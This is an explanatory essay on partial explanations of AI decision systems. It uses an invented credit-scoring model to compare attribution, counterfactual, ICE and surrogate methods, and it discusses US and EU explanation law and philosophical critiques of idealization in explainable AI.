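# Partial explanations of AI systems: can they meet people's needs without misleading them?

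## What is a partial explanation of an AI system?

An explanation of an AI system is an account of why the system produced a certain output, such as why a bank's software rejected a loan application. The idea dates back at least to the 1970s, when the medical program MYCIN had a component for explaining its advice (Martens, Shmueli and colleagues, *Beware of "Explanations" of AI*, 2025). Research on the subject is now called explainable AI, and almost all the explanations it produces are partial. A partial explanation omits some of the factors behind an output, covers only some cases or some aspects of the system, or substitutes something simpler for the system.

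An explanation is not defective just because it is partial. *Properties and Challenges of LLM-Generated Explanations* (2024) describes human explanations as often incomplete too, because speakers take common knowledge for granted and mention only some of the causes. Listeners usually fill the gaps correctly, but with an unfamiliar machine they may fill them wrongly, and then even an explanation made up entirely of true statements can leave them with a false belief. An explanation is adequate if its recipients can use it to do what they need to do without forming false beliefs that matter for that purpose. It is misleading if it leads them to false conclusions, whether or not anyone intended that.

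### Why nobody hands over the whole model

A small enough model can be explained completely. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, write that a simple model is its own best explanation, since it represents itself perfectly and people can understand it. But models stop being simple very quickly as they grow. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations Without Opening the Black Box*, trained a neural network to predict law students' first-year grades from three inputs: race, earlier grades and an entrance exam score. Even this small network had 40 interdependent neurons and 941 weights, the numbers that training adjusts. A student who received all 941 weights would still not know why the network predicted a poor grade. Larger networks of the time had millions of interacting variables, and today's have far more.

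A model can be hard to understand even when all its inputs have familiar names. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, point out that when hundreds or thousands of features contribute to a prediction, no user can be expected to follow it, even if every weight is open to inspection. An explanation is faithful to the extent that it matches what drives the output, and they observe that it can rarely be completely faithful unless it is the complete description of the model. For a model with that many features, a completely faithful explanation would therefore usually be too much for a user to follow.

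A partial explanation can be a proof of a single decision rather than an account of the whole model. For a refused application, the proof gives the smallest set of facts about the applicant that guarantees the refusal, whatever the other facts are. In *Fair and Adequate Explanations*, Asher, Paul and Russell (2020) grant that such proofs are valid and complete, but object that they may be too complex for people to understand and require too much computation. Their procedure for finding one may have to solve a separate problem for each feature involved, and those problems belong to a class (NP) for which nobody knows an efficient general method.

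Sometimes an explanation is partial because the system's owner withholds details. Wachter and colleagues write that companies may do this to protect trade secrets or other people's privacy, or because they worry that applicants will game the system. In such cases, a readable account of the algorithm may well exist, but the applicant gets only part of it.

*Explaining Explanations* (2018) treats completeness as a matter of degree. An explanation is more complete when it lets people anticipate the system's behaviour in more situations, and the paper holds that completeness and readability are hard to achieve together. This seems right as a general tendency, but not for every statement, because a one-sentence explanation can be exactly true. A short explanation may cover fewer situations and still be accurate, and missing coverage affects a reader differently from inaccuracy.

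### Three ways of being partial

The simplest way for an explanation to be partial is to omit factors. For example, a bank may have five reasons for its decision and tell the applicant two. Both can be correct, but the applicant can't tell from them how many others there were. Readers do not reliably notice such gaps. In the experiments in *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword* (2023), people interpreted the stated information well but struggled to identify what the explanations had left unspecified.

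An explanation can also cover only some cases or aspects. Researchers call an explanation of one output local and an explanation of the whole model global. A local explanation can be correct for one person but not for another. Asher and colleagues imagine a retiree on a fixed income and someone at the start of a promising career who both earn €50,000; the bank's explanation to one need not hold for the other. It is easier to overlook that an explanation covers only certain aspects. Martens and colleagues distinguish between why the system denied someone credit and why that person is not creditworthy. A method that examines the model can answer the first question. McDermid, Jia and colleagues (2021), in *Artificial intelligence explainability*, add that such methods may show which feature has a large weight, but the reasons for that weight come from decisions people made when they trained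 the model.

The remaining way is to approximate, which means describing a simpler model as if it were the real one. Some of the statements in such an explanation are strictly false. Wachter and colleagues point out that simple local imitations of a model can be accurate for the current input and arbitrarily bad for others.

Real explanations mix all of these. Wachter and colleagues describe a trade-off between how good an approximation is, how easy it is to understand, and what range of cases it is valid for. A designer who wants an explanation that is both short and accurate will probably have to accept one that is valid for a narrower range of cases.

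Some bad explanations are wrong rather than partial, and adding more information would not correct them. Martens and colleagues give the example of a bank that cites "employment stability" when its model does not use that factor.

### An invented credit model

Suppose we know exactly how a bank scores loan applicants. It starts with the 60 points that a reference applicant scores, then adds or subtracts a fixed number of points for each characteristic that differs from the reference applicant's. The bank approves anyone who scores 50 or more.

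| Characteristic | Points | Applicant A | Applicant B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recent default on a debt | −30 | −30 | no default |
| Six credit cards | −15 | −15 | −15 |
| No credit cards | −15 | | |
| Three credit cards | +10 | | |
| A certain postcode | −10 | −10 | −10 |
| Higher income | +10 or +20 | +20 | +10 |
| Score, starting from 60 | | 25 | 45 |

The bank refuses both A and B. The table is a complete explanation of the model, and it is short enough for the bank to print in full. Real lenders' models may be far too complicated for that. The applicant sees only the bank's letter, but because this model is so small, anyone with the table can check a partial explanation against it and see what is missing.

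### What the common methods show and leave out

**Feature attribution** gives each input a number for its contribution to one output. Lundberg and Lee, whose method SHAP is among the best known, write the general form as

$$g(z') = \phi_0 + \sum_{i=1}^{M} \phi_i z'_i$$

where $\phi_0$ is a starting value, $\phi_i$ is the contribution of feature $i$, and $z'_i$ is 1 if the feature is present and 0 if it is absent. For A this is 60 − 30 − 15 − 10 + 20 = 25. Everything depends on the starting value. SHAP begins from the average prediction, so that in a linear model with independent features the contribution of a feature is its weight times the distance of its value from the average. Another method, DeepLIFT, starts from a reference input that the user chooses, which is closer to what the invented bank does. Now let the bank choose B as the reference. A's attribution becomes −30 for the default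 and +10 for income, starting from 45, and the total is again 25. The cards and the postcode have vanished, because B has them too. Neither attribution contains an error.

An attribution also leaves out what would happen if a feature changed. A reads "six credit cards: −15" and might reasonably close all six, but A's score would stay at 25 because having no cards also lowers it by 15 points. SHAP averages a feature's effect over all the orders in which one could add the features. In models where features interact, that average need not equal the effect of any change a person could make.

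A **counterfactual explanation** describes a small change to the input that would have changed the output. In an example from Wachter and colleagues, a bank refuses a loan to someone who earns £30,000 and tells them it would have offered the loan if they earned £45,000. Wachter and colleagues deliberately limit the information so that the applicant can act on it without understanding the model's internal logic. But one counterfactual describes only one route to a different result. It omits everything that has to stay the same, and several other counterfactuals may be equally true of the same person.

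Asher and colleagues show how a true but partial explanation can hide a bias. Suppose a woman who earns €50,000 is told, correctly, that she would have got a loan if she earned €100,000. It may also be true that a man with her salary would have got it. They call such a decision overdetermined, and a bank that wants to conceal the bias can mention only her salary. A real example of this asymmetry is the law-school network of Wachter and colleagues, where the counterfactuals for Black students changed their race but those for white students did not, even though the network was the same. They therefore warn that a counterfactual that leaves an attribute unchanged is not evidence that the attribute was irrelevant.

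**ICE (individual conditional expectation) curves** plot how the output for one case changes as one input varies and the others stay fixed. Goldstein, Kapelner and colleagues introduced them in *Peeking Inside the Black Box* (2013) because the usual plot shows only an average over all cases. They fitted a model to a clinical trial in which 156 depressed patients received either cognitive therapy or the drug paroxetine. On average, the choice of treatment made no difference to the predicted outcome, but the curves showed that the predicted difference for individual patients ranged from −3 to +3 points on a standard depression scale. The model generally predicted better outcomes with therapy for married patients and with the drug for unmarried ones.

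A's curve over the number of credit cards passes through 25 points at no cards, 50 at three and 25 at six. The attribution could not show this. B's curve has the same shape but is 20 points higher, because this model adds points together. The curve leaves out every other input, so A would learn nothing from it about the default. It may also pass through combinations of inputs that did not appear in the training data. Goldstein and colleagues examined a model that predicted rising quality for low-alcohol wines in a range of pH where the data contained no such wines.

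**Surrogate models** are simple models that imitate a complex one and appear in its place. Some imitate the whole model. LIME, the method of Ribeiro and colleagues, builds one around a single case. It generates altered versions of the case, obtains the real model's output for each, gives more weight to the versions that resemble the original, and fits a short linear model to the results. In symbols it looks for the explanation $g$ that minimises

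$$\mathcal{L}(f, g, \pi_x) + \Omega(g)$$

where the first term measures how badly $g$ imitates the real model $f$ near the case $x$, and the second penalises complexity. For text the penalty is a hard limit on the number of words in the explanation. So LIME is partial in all the ways described above at once, and it can still be very useful. Ribeiro and colleagues applied it to a classifier that told posts about Christianity from posts about atheism with 94% accuracy. The explanation of one post listed words such as "Posting" and "Host". "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism class. A developer needs no complete account of the model to see from this that the accuracy figure is worthless as a guide to new data.

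The simple form can also hide a factor. Ribeiro and colleagues note that an explanation built from the presence or absence of image patches cannot express why a model labels sepia-toned pictures as retro. In the credit model, a straight-line surrogate fitted to the scores for zero, three and six cards would be flat, giving the number of cards no effect. A line fitted only between three and six cards falls steeply, which is correct near A, but extended to zero cards it predicts a score of 75 for A, when the true score is 25. Wachter and colleagues found similar instability in local models, whose estimates of importance varied widely even with a single variable.

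### Three letters to applicant A

Suppose the bank can send A one of three letters. The first gives the full attribution: default −30, six cards −15, postcode −10, income +20. The second is a notice listing A's two largest negative factors, the recent default and the six credit cards. The third is one sentence: "With three cards you would have been approved."

All three are true. With three cards A gains 25 points, from −15 to +10, and reaches 50 exactly.

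A would probably conclude from the first letter that the default is the main problem and that little can be done until it is no longer recent. The default does have the largest number, but the cards, with half that number, are enough to reverse the decision. But A learns only from the first letter that the postcode counted, so the other two letters are useless for checking a suspicion that the bank penalises certain neighbourhoods.

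The second letter is more complete than it looks, because the two factors it lists, a recent default and six cards, guarantee a refusal in this model. Even with the highest income band and a different postcode, an applicant with both would score only 35. The two factors are therefore a logically complete proof of the refusal, of the kind that Asher and colleagues discuss. But A might wrongly conclude that both need fixing. A would have scored 55 without the default and 50 with three cards, so either change alone would have been enough for approval. The same kind of notice sent to B would list the cards and the postcode, which don't guarantee a refusal, since someone with both can still be approved, at 55, if their income is in the higher band. A reader can't tell from the wording whether the listed factors guarantee a refusal.

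The third letter gives A something to do. But it makes the default look unimportant, even though the default lowered A's score more than anything else. A could also easily take the sentence for a promise. If A's income fell into the lower band while A was closing accounts, A would score 40 with three cards and the bank would refuse again. The choice of counterfactual matters even more for B, who would have scored 70 with three cards, 55 in the higher income band, and 55 with a different postcode. The bank can truthfully tell B about income without mentioning the postcode.

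Whether any of this harms A depends on why A wants the explanation, which could be to get the loan next year, to dispute the decision, or just to understand it. Measures of faithfulness alone would not show which letters would serve A and which would mislead A, since none of them misstates the model.

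## What do different people need an explanation for, and what does the law entitle them to?

Several people besides Applicant A might want an explanation of the bank's refusal. The loan officer may have to defend the decision, a developer may suspect a fault in the model, and a regulator may be looking for discrimination. In *What Do We Want From Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)?*, Langer, Oster and colleagues (2021) sort such people into five classes: users, developers, affected parties such as A, regulators, and deployers, who put a system into service. From more than 100 publications, they compiled nearly thirty things that researchers expect explanations to deliver, and matched each to the people most likely to want it. For instance, they matched fairness to affected parties and regulators, and finding bugs to developers.

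The list records what researchers have claimed more than what anyone has shown. Most of the publications did not test whether explanations provide the claimed benefit, and when a publication named no stakeholder, Langer and colleagues chose one, mostly by common sense. Their model of how explanations work is more useful for judging a partial explanation. In the model, a method produces information, which improves someone's understanding, and this helps that person get what they wanted. Either of the last two steps can fail. A person might misread an accurate notice, or understand it but have no way to act on it. A bank that checked only the accuracy of its notices would miss both problems.

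Suresh, Gomez and colleagues (2021), in *Beyond Expertise and Roles*, argue against inferring people's needs from their role or level of expertise. Classifying people by role may group doctors and patients together as "consumers" of a model, although they know different amounts of medicine and probably need different explanations. A scale from novice to expert ignores what people know from experience. Their framework therefore describes what people know separately from what they need. Knowledge can be formal, instrumental (skill in using tools) or personal, and it can concern machine learning, the field the data come from, or the social setting. Needs range from long-term goals to immediate tasks. A, for example, may know nothing about machine learning but be the only person who knows that the default on A's record belongs to someone else.

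Interviews in industry suggest that organisations do not serve people like A well. Suresh and colleagues cite interviews by Bhatt and colleagues, who found that many organisations say they want to give users insight into their systems, but only their own developers use the explanation methods. They also cite Cai and colleagues, who interviewed medical practitioners who wanted a primer on AI but already understood from other clinical technologies that a model's output would not be perfect, and could list test cases for the model.

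### Four people and one refusal

The table below applies this to the invented bank. Its rows describe tasks, and one person can have several of them.

| Person | Task | Question | Least information that answers it | Most harmful omission |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applicant | Reapply, or dispute the refusal | What can I change? Is something wrong? | An achievable change and what must stay the same; for a dispute, the facts that counted against them | A false record that lowered the score |
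| Loan officer | Follow or override the model | Does the score already include what I know? | The list of inputs | That the score already includes a certain fact |
| Developer | Find and fix faults | Will the model work on new cases? | How the output changes across many cases | A pattern that exists only in the training data |
| Auditor or regulator | Look for discrimination | Do similar people from different groups get different results? | Decisions on matched applicants, both approved and refused | The factor that separates the groups |

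Suppose the default on A's record belongs to another customer with the same name. Without it A would have scored 55, so the bank refused A because of a clerical error. If the bank tells A only that three credit cards would have been enough, A may close three accounts, get the loan and never discover the false record, which other lenders could go on using. That explanation tells A enough to reapply, but A also needs to know that the bank counted the default to complain about the error.

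The loan officer instead has to decide when to override the model, which requires knowing which inputs it uses but depends less on the exact points. An officer who is inclined to approve A because A earns well would be counting the income twice, since the score of 25 already includes 20 points for it. But an officer who has seen a letter confirming A's promotion next month has information the model doesn't use, and may have a good reason to override it.

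A developer learns little from A's case alone. The model deducts 15 points for having no credit cards, the same as for having six. That could reflect a real difference in how people repay loans, or it could be an accident caused by a few unusual customers in the training data. The developer would want to see the curve for many applicants and know how many of them had no cards. There is no reason to mention any of this in a notice to A, because A has six cards.

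To check for discrimination, the auditor needs the bank's records of both the people it accepted and the people it refused. The sentence about three cards might help A get the loan, but the auditor learns nothing from it about the postcode. Even thousands of notices would not be enough, because the bank sends them only to people it refuses. B scores 45 and is refused, while someone who differs from B only in postcode scores 55 and gets a loan but no notice. The auditor has to compare those two people to find any discrimination. The auditor must also find out who lives in the postcode, which the model may not record.

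These records would be of little use to A, who wants to know what to do next. So the bank cannot make one explanation adequate for everyone by lengthening it. It has to decide whom each explanation is for, and the law partly determines that choice.

### What American lenders may leave out

A legal duty to explain also sets what the decision-maker may leave out. In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act forbids lenders to discriminate on grounds such as race, sex and age. It also requires them to give applicants they refuse a statement of specific reasons, or to tell them how to get one. Regulation B, which implements the act, requires the statement to give the "principal reason(s)" for the decision.

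The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the main federal regulator of consumer finance, publishes the official commentary on the regulation. Under its *Comment for 1002.9*, a lender need not list any particular number of reasons, but more than four are "not likely to be helpful to the applicant". The reasons must accurately describe factors the lender scored, even if the applicant cannot see how a factor such as the age of a car relates to creditworthiness. The lender must give every principal reason, but it need not describe how or why a factor counted against the applicant, so it may write "length of residence" instead of "too short a period of residence".

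In the invented model, this last permission means the bank could tell A that one reason was "number of credit cards" without saying whether six is too many or too few. Most people would probably guess correctly that six is too many. But the bank could give the same reason to an applicant with no cards, who might not guess that the model rates people with three more highly.

Neither the act nor the regulation defines a principal reason precisely. For lenders that use a scoring system, the commentary accepts several ways of choosing the reasons. One is to compare the applicant's points on each factor with the average for a reference group, and to report the factors with the largest shortfalls:

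$$d_j = \bar{s}_j - s_j$$

Here $s_j$ is the applicant's score on factor $j$ and $\bar{s}_j$ is the reference group's average score on it. The reference group can be all applicants or only those who scored at or slightly above the pass mark. The choice can change the notice. Suppose the invented bank has the following averages and reports the two largest shortfalls to B.

| Factor | B's points | Average just above the pass mark | B's shortfall | Average of all applicants | B's shortfall |
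|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credit cards | −15 | −5 | 10 | −3 | 12 |
| Income | +10 | +18 | 8 | +12 | 2 |
| Postcode | −10 | −8 | 2 | −2 | 8 |
| Recent default | 0 | −12 | none | −3 | none |

B fell short on cards and income compared with applicants who only just passed, but on cards and postcode compared with all applicants. The commentary accepts either method, so the bank can keep the postcode out of B's notice by choosing the first group. B could reasonably argue that the postcode was a principal reason, because a different postcode would have brought B's score to 55. But the same is true of a higher income or fewer cards. If a principal reason is any factor that could have reversed the decision, B has three, and a notice that lists two omits one. Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan (2019), in *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons*, point out that neither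 method measures the distance to the pass mark, and that it is unclear whether lenders use these methods.

A separate law, the Fair Credit Reporting Act, requires a lender that relied on a credit score to disclose up to four key factors that lowered the score, or five if one is the number of recent inquiries about the applicant. Disclosing these factors does not satisfy the duty to give reasons for refusing a loan, because they explain the score and the lender may have refused for other reasons.

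### The CFPB's withdrawn guidance on algorithms

The CFPB has twice addressed how these rules apply to complex models. *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022) took the position that lenders may not use a model so complex that they cannot give specific and accurate reasons for its decisions, and that failing to understand their own model is no defence. A note in the circular added that many explanation methods only approximate the model, and that lenders must be able to validate the approximation, which may be impossible for some models. That requirement would apply to a surrogate such as LIME.

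The CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2023-03* (2023) dealt with vague reasons for refusing credit. Under the circular, lenders cannot just tick the closest reason on Regulation B's sample forms if that reason is inaccurate. If a model refuses someone because of their profession, "insufficient projected income" would probably not do, even if the lender treats the profession as a sign of future income. If a lender cuts someone's credit limit because of where they shop, "purchasing history" would probably be too broad, and the lender would have to give details, such as the type of shop or goods.

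The CFPB withdrew both circulars on 12 May 2025 (*Withdrawn Guidance*). They were among 67 documents it withdrew that day, by the National Consumer Law Center's count (NCLC, 2025). In its Federal Register notice (2025), the agency explained that it would issue guidance only where this was necessary and reduced the compliance burden, that it was cutting back its enforcement, and that nobody had a strong claim to rely on non-binding documents. It also complained that many of its guidance documents had gone beyond the statutes, but it did not give either circular as an example. The withdrawal is "not necessarily final".

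The duty to give specific and accurate reasons comes from the act and Regulation B, which the withdrawal notice did not change. The circulars themselves imposed no legal requirements. Even the rule against ticking the closest reason on the form comes from an appendix to the regulation. Lenders and applicants have lost the agency's explicit application of these rules to machine learning, including its examples and its remark about validation. Consumer lawyers can still cite the withdrawn documents, and the NCLC explains how, but a lender now has less reason to expect the CFPB to act on a vague notice to an applicant.

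### The European right to meaningful information

In the European Union, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions about them. The EU's Court of Justice interpreted this phrase on 27 February 2025 in *CK v Magistrat der Stadt Wien*. A mobile phone company had refused CK a contract because of an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria. The contract would have cost €10 a month, according to Lawyers Week. CK was especially puzzled because her credit score was good, according to *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025).

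The agency had only assessed CK, and the phone company had refused her. But according to Mondaq, the Court had ruled in an earlier case about the credit agency SCHUFA that a score is a decision in its own right if another company "draws strongly" on it. Without that ruling, the agency could have referred CK to the phone company, which might not know how the agency calculated its score.

According to the CJEU's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the explanation must enable a person to understand the automated decision and challenge it. In datenrecht.ch's summary, CK must be able to understand which of her personal data the agency used and how. Neither a complex mathematical formula nor a detailed description of every step meets the standard. According to the Data Protection Hub's *CJEU, judgment of 27 February 2025, C-203/22, Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, the agency has to explain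 the procedure and principles it applied but need not disclose the algorithm.

This legal rule is unusual because an explanation can break it by being too complete. A list of the law-school network's 941 weights, for example, would not satisfy the Court. The invented bank's table is just as complete, but anyone can read it.

American and European law also allow different omissions. An American lender must give the principal reasons but need not explain how they counted, whereas the Court's standard requires that explanation too. A notice to A that names only the default and the six cards may well be enough in the United States, but in Europe the bank would be safer giving the full attribution, including the points.

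Trade secrets were a large part of the dispute. Austrian law generally denied people access if it would endanger a business secret, and datenschutz-notizen reports that the agency claimed secrecy for its calculation logic and its exact data sources. The Court did not accept a blanket exception. A data protection authority or a court has to weigh the interests in each case, and it can examine the secret material in private. The law now allows that authority or court to receive a fuller explanation than the applicant does. CK might never see the protected details, but someone other than the agency can check whether it has good grounds for withholding them.

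Article 86 of the EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, gives people a further right. It applies when a deployer bases a decision on certain high-risk systems, including those that assess people's creditworthiness, and the decision seriously affects someone. That person can ask for a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role in the decision and of the decision's main elements. The phrase "main elements", like "principal reasons", allows an explanation to leave things out. The act takes effect in stages, so whether A could rely on Article 86 depends on when the bank made its decision.

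All of these rights belong to the person the decision affects, and they help an auditor only indirectly. The American notices are meant partly to prevent discrimination, on the theory that lenders will be more reluctant to discriminate if they know they must explain a refusal. That may be true, but notices that never mention the postcode put little pressure on a lender to stop using it.

### The assumptions behind a short explanation

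A notice can satisfy the law and still give its recipient little help in deciding what to do. Barocas and colleagues examine counterfactual explanations and the "principal reasons" required by American credit law, which disclose only a few of the factors behind a decision. They argue that both depend on assumptions that are easy to overlook.

The most important is that a change in a factor corresponds to something a person can do. Suppose a lender considers income and length of employment, and tells an applicant to earn $5,000 more. She finds a better-paid job, which resets her length of employment to zero, and the lender refuses her again. If she had stayed and waited for a raise, an increase of less than $5,000 might have been enough, because her length of employment would have grown too. The advice was correct only if nothing else changed, and she had no way of knowing that her length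 of employment counted.

Another assumption is that a lender can compare such different factors using only its own data. To find the smallest change, it has to decide how many dollars of income equal a year of employment. One lender might use its data to put a year at $5,000, and another might put it at $10,000. The two could then give the same person different advice, and neither figure reflects how much money, time or effort the change would take for that person. Barocas and colleagues would prefer to measure that, but they recognise that it varies from one applicant to the next.

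Measuring how hard each change is for the applicant would also create a danger. If a lender always recommends the easiest change, it will not mention factors that people cannot change, such as race, even if the decision depended heavily on them. Applicants might then believe their own choices were to blame. An applicant who wants to know whether the decision was fair may need to hear about those factors, even though they cannot change them.

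Short explanations also ignore the rest of the applicant's life. Someone who needs a job with better health insurance should probably take it, even if her lender's notice implies that she should stay in her current job. Short explanations also assume that the model does not change, that it always responds to a change in the same direction, and that its only output is yes or no. But lenders regularly retrain their models. A model might give higher scores to people who have been in their job for two to four years and lower scores to those who have stayed for five, so an applicant who waits too long is worse off. Many lenders also set an interest rate. An applicant who learns how to qualify for an expensive loan may not realise that a cheaper one was possible, or that it would have required different changes.

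Barocas and colleagues also see difficulties in asking lenders to fix these problems with more information. A lender could give better advice if it knew about an applicant's health, family and plans, but few people would want their bank to collect all that. If it offers many alternatives, or a tool for trying out changes, outsiders may eventually reconstruct the model. If it chooses on the applicant's behalf, it could use that power in its own interest, for example by explaining how to get the loan that earns it the most.

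### What a lender could reply

A lender could reply that it never offered advice, only a statement of principal reasons that justifies the refusal and leaves the applicant to decide what to do about it. Barocas and colleagues accept this distinction. On their account, giving principal reasons respects people by telling them what counted against them, while giving counterfactuals respects them by telling them what would work. The objections about cost and about other parts of life therefore apply mainly to counterfactuals. But the lender's reply is weak in the United States, because Congress also wanted the notices to educate applicants. According to the Senate report of 1976, people would learn "where and how their credit status is deficient". An applicant who is told only "number of credit cards" learns where their credit status is deficient but not how.

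A lender cannot know whether an applicant is about to change jobs, so it shouldn't be expected to give perfectly tailored advice. But it does know which factors have to stay the same, and it should list them. The invented bank could write to A: "With three cards, and with your income unchanged, you would have scored 50, which is just enough." That is only a little longer than the original sentence, and it would stop A from cutting back on work while closing the accounts.

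Some of the remaining problems have practical solutions. A lender can build a model in which having fewer cards never lowers the score, though the model will be somewhat less accurate if people without cards really do repay less reliably. It can also promise that an applicant who makes the recommended change will get the loan, even if the model has changed in the meantime. Wachter and colleagues have argued that the law should treat a counterfactual as such a promise. A lender would understandably refuse to be bound forever, but it could agree to six months. Wachter and colleagues also suggest giving several counterfactuals, and calculating changes in income and career together so that they describe something that could really happen.

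The lender would probably object that explanations could expose its model. That risk is real for a tool that answers unlimited questions but seems small for a letter with three alternatives, although someone who collected enough letters could learn a good deal. The concern that applicants will game the system is a better reason to withhold the exact number of points than to withhold the fact that a factor counted. After the Dun & Bradstreet case, a European lender cannot justify withholding an explanation just by calling its method a secret.

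Barocas and colleagues propose that, at a minimum, lenders disclose how they generate their explanations. This would cost lenders very little and reveal almost nothing about the model. B would learn that the bank had compared B with people who only just passed, and could ask what the notice would have listed if the bank had used all applicants instead. Few applicants would think to ask that, but a consumer organisation or a regulator would. More ambitiously, Barocas and colleagues propose a fiduciary duty, which would legally oblige lenders to act in the applicant's interest, as a lawyer must for a client. This would address the lender's power to choose what to mention, which disclosure alone leaves in place. A lender could fairly object that it is the other party to the transaction and cannot also be the applicant's adviser. Barocas and colleagues also call for research on what people do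 after reading such explanations, since argument alone cannot settle which notices help.

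## When does leaving something out simplify, and when does it mislead?

Some computer scientists think it is a mistake to look for a good partial explanation at all. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, writes that explanations of black-box models "must be wrong". She calls a model a black box if it is too complicated for anyone to follow or if its owner keeps it secret. She uses "explanation" to mean a surrogate model, which is a second model built to imitate the black box. She reasons that if the surrogate matched the black box everywhere, nobody would need the black box, so the two must differ somewhere, and the explanation is false wherever they differ.

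In practice, people can't tell where a partial explanation is false. Suppose an explanation model agrees with the black box 90% of the time. Rudin concludes that a tenth of the explanations are incorrect, and that someone who doesn't know which ones has no good reason to trust any of them or the black box.

Even if a simpler model matched a black box's outputs perfectly, that would not show which factors the black box uses. Rudin gives the example of COMPAS, a commercial program that American courts use to estimate whether someone will be arrested again. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear model to COMPAS, found that race mattered in that model, and accused COMPAS of depending on race. But age and criminal history correlate with race in the data, so a model that uses race can match the outputs of one that doesn't. Rudin thinks it entirely possible that COMPAS does not depend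 on race beyond those correlations. She would rather call such models "summaries of predictions" than explanations.

Her remedy is to stop using black boxes for serious decisions. She reports that a model with three rules, based only on age and past crimes, predicts re-arrest about as accurately as COMPAS, which needs more than 130 inputs. Where such a model exists, her advice is hard to fault. But her claim that simple models usually do as well is about structured data with meaningful features, such as a table of loan applicants. She accepts that even defining interpretability is much harder for images.

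Her argument that explanations must be wrong applies only when the explanation is a model that stands in for another model. People can also explain a model by making statements about it. For example, "With three cards, A would have scored 50" is exactly true of the invented bank's model, even though nobody could rebuild the model from it. In *Interpretability and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence*, Mittelstadt distinguishes such statements from approximations, and treats an approximation as a tool from which people can derive explanatory statements.

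Rudin objects to explanations that are correct but leave out too much. Saliency maps highlight the parts of a picture that influenced a classifier. She shows that, for one photograph of a dog, the maps for the labels "Siberian husky" and "transverse flute" look essentially the same. Someone who sees only the husky map may think it explains the label, although it would support the flute label equally well. This is a good objection to saliency maps, but it doesn't show that every omission is as bad.

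### False models that scientists keep

Scientists often use idealizations, which are deliberate distortions in a model or theory meant to bring out what matters. Fleisher (2022) argues that LIME's simple local models are idealizations, so their falsehoods need not stop anyone from understanding the black box. In *SIDEs*, Sullivan (2024) agrees that falsehood alone is not the problem, but asks which distortions are harmless.

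She compares two models. The ideal gas law relates the pressure, volume and temperature of a gas by assuming that its particles do not interact. They do interact, but at low pressure and high temperature this barely affects the result. Physicists can check this by adding terms that describe the interactions more and more accurately, and each new term contributes less. At high pressure the law fails, and they switch to another equation.

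RIVM, the Dutch public health institute, built the other model in 2021 to track nitrogen pollution. To save computation, the model treated nitrogen from roads as if it spread only 5 km, and nitrogen from farms as if it spread much further. RIVM later removed this distortion because it made farms seem responsible for too much of the pollution.

Both models contain falsehoods, and whether a falsehood is harmless depends on the question the model is used to answer. People wanted to know how much of the nitrogen came from farms and how much from roads, and the 5 km limit in RIVM's model changed the answer, even though its distortion may look like the more modest of the two. Someone studying the air beside a motorway could presumably have used the same model without harm. Whether an omission is harmless also depends on the question. A's postcode is irrelevant to whether three cards would be enough,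 but an auditor looking for discrimination would need it.

The philosopher Michael Strevens's theory of idealization fits the gas law well. He holds that a good idealization keeps the factors that make a difference to the outcome and distorts only those that don't. Fleisher argues that feature attributions fit this account because they are simple, identify which features made a difference, and focus on one of the many patterns in a model. If LIME identifies an applicant's high debt as the main reason for a refusal, it does so by treating the model as linear near that applicant, and this distortion may well be harmless.

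Sullivan objects that Fleisher shows what these methods aim for, but not that they succeed. Physicists know when they can ignore the interactions between particles, but the recipient of a LIME explanation usually doesn't know whether the features it omits can be ignored, and often the lender doesn't either.

### Sullivan's stages

Sullivan's framework, SIDEs, is a sequence of checks, and an explanation that fails any of them is not a successful idealization. The first check concerns purpose. Ribeiro and colleagues designed LIME to establish users' trust, but Sullivan points out that trust can mean different things. Patients often trust a diagnosis without understanding it, while in other settings people won't trust a decision until they understand the reasons for it. A method might achieve one kind of trust without the other.

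The next stage concerns what she calls the idealization practice, meaning how a method distorts the model and why that kind of distortion suits the purpose. She uses Strevens's theory, which is one such practice, as a working hypothesis because researchers in explainable AI have rarely stated which practice they follow.

Every practice has ideals, such as simplicity or isolating the factors that made a difference, and someone has to turn them into rules that an explanation can meet or break. The last stage is the explanation that users see. The gas law works partly because its users know enough physics to understand where it is inaccurate. A bank's customers lack that kind of background knowledge, so an explanation that passes every technical test can still fail with them. It succeeds at this stage only if users recognise how limited it is.

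Whether a particular omission is acceptable depends partly on the stages but mostly on the rules, of which Sullivan proposes three.

### The map, elimination and probabilistic rules

Let $b$ be the black box and $e$ the explanation model. The **map** rule requires them to give the same output for every input:

$$\forall x:\; b(x) = e(x)$$

Existing methods do not achieve this. Sullivan cites a test in which the best method came close to only 85% agreement with the black box. Passing would not be enough anyway, because map does not depend on which features the explanation names. Suppose everyone in the penalised postcode uses the same branch of the bank. An explanation model that deducted 10 points for the branch would match every decision without mentioning the postcode. ProPublica's model of COMPAS has the same problem.

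The **elimination** rule does depend on which features the explanation names. Let $X$ be all the features of a case and $I_e$ the features that the explanation treats as irrelevant. The decision has to stay the same whichever of the supposedly irrelevant features we remove, singly or together:

$$\forall\, Y \subseteq I_e:\; b(X \setminus Y) = b(X)$$

The **probabilistic** rule relaxes either of these. It requires only that the chosen rule holds for a case with a probability above some threshold $t$:

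$$\forall x:\; P(\text{rule}(x)) > t$$

Sullivan thinks this could suit a developer looking for faults or bias across many cases. It suits a loan applicant less well, because someone who has been refused a loan wants the actual reason, not the most probable one. She also doubts that even a threshold of 0.8 is high enough to show that an explanation identifies the causes of a decision.

Elimination is easy to try on the invented bank. An applicant can't have no income or no postcode, so removing a feature here means resetting it to the reference applicant's value, which contributes zero points. The pass mark is 50, and before any feature is removed, A scores 25 and B scores 45.

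| Applicant and factors named | Factors left out | Score when they are removed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: default, six cards | Postcode, income | Postcode 35, income 5, both 15 | Passes |
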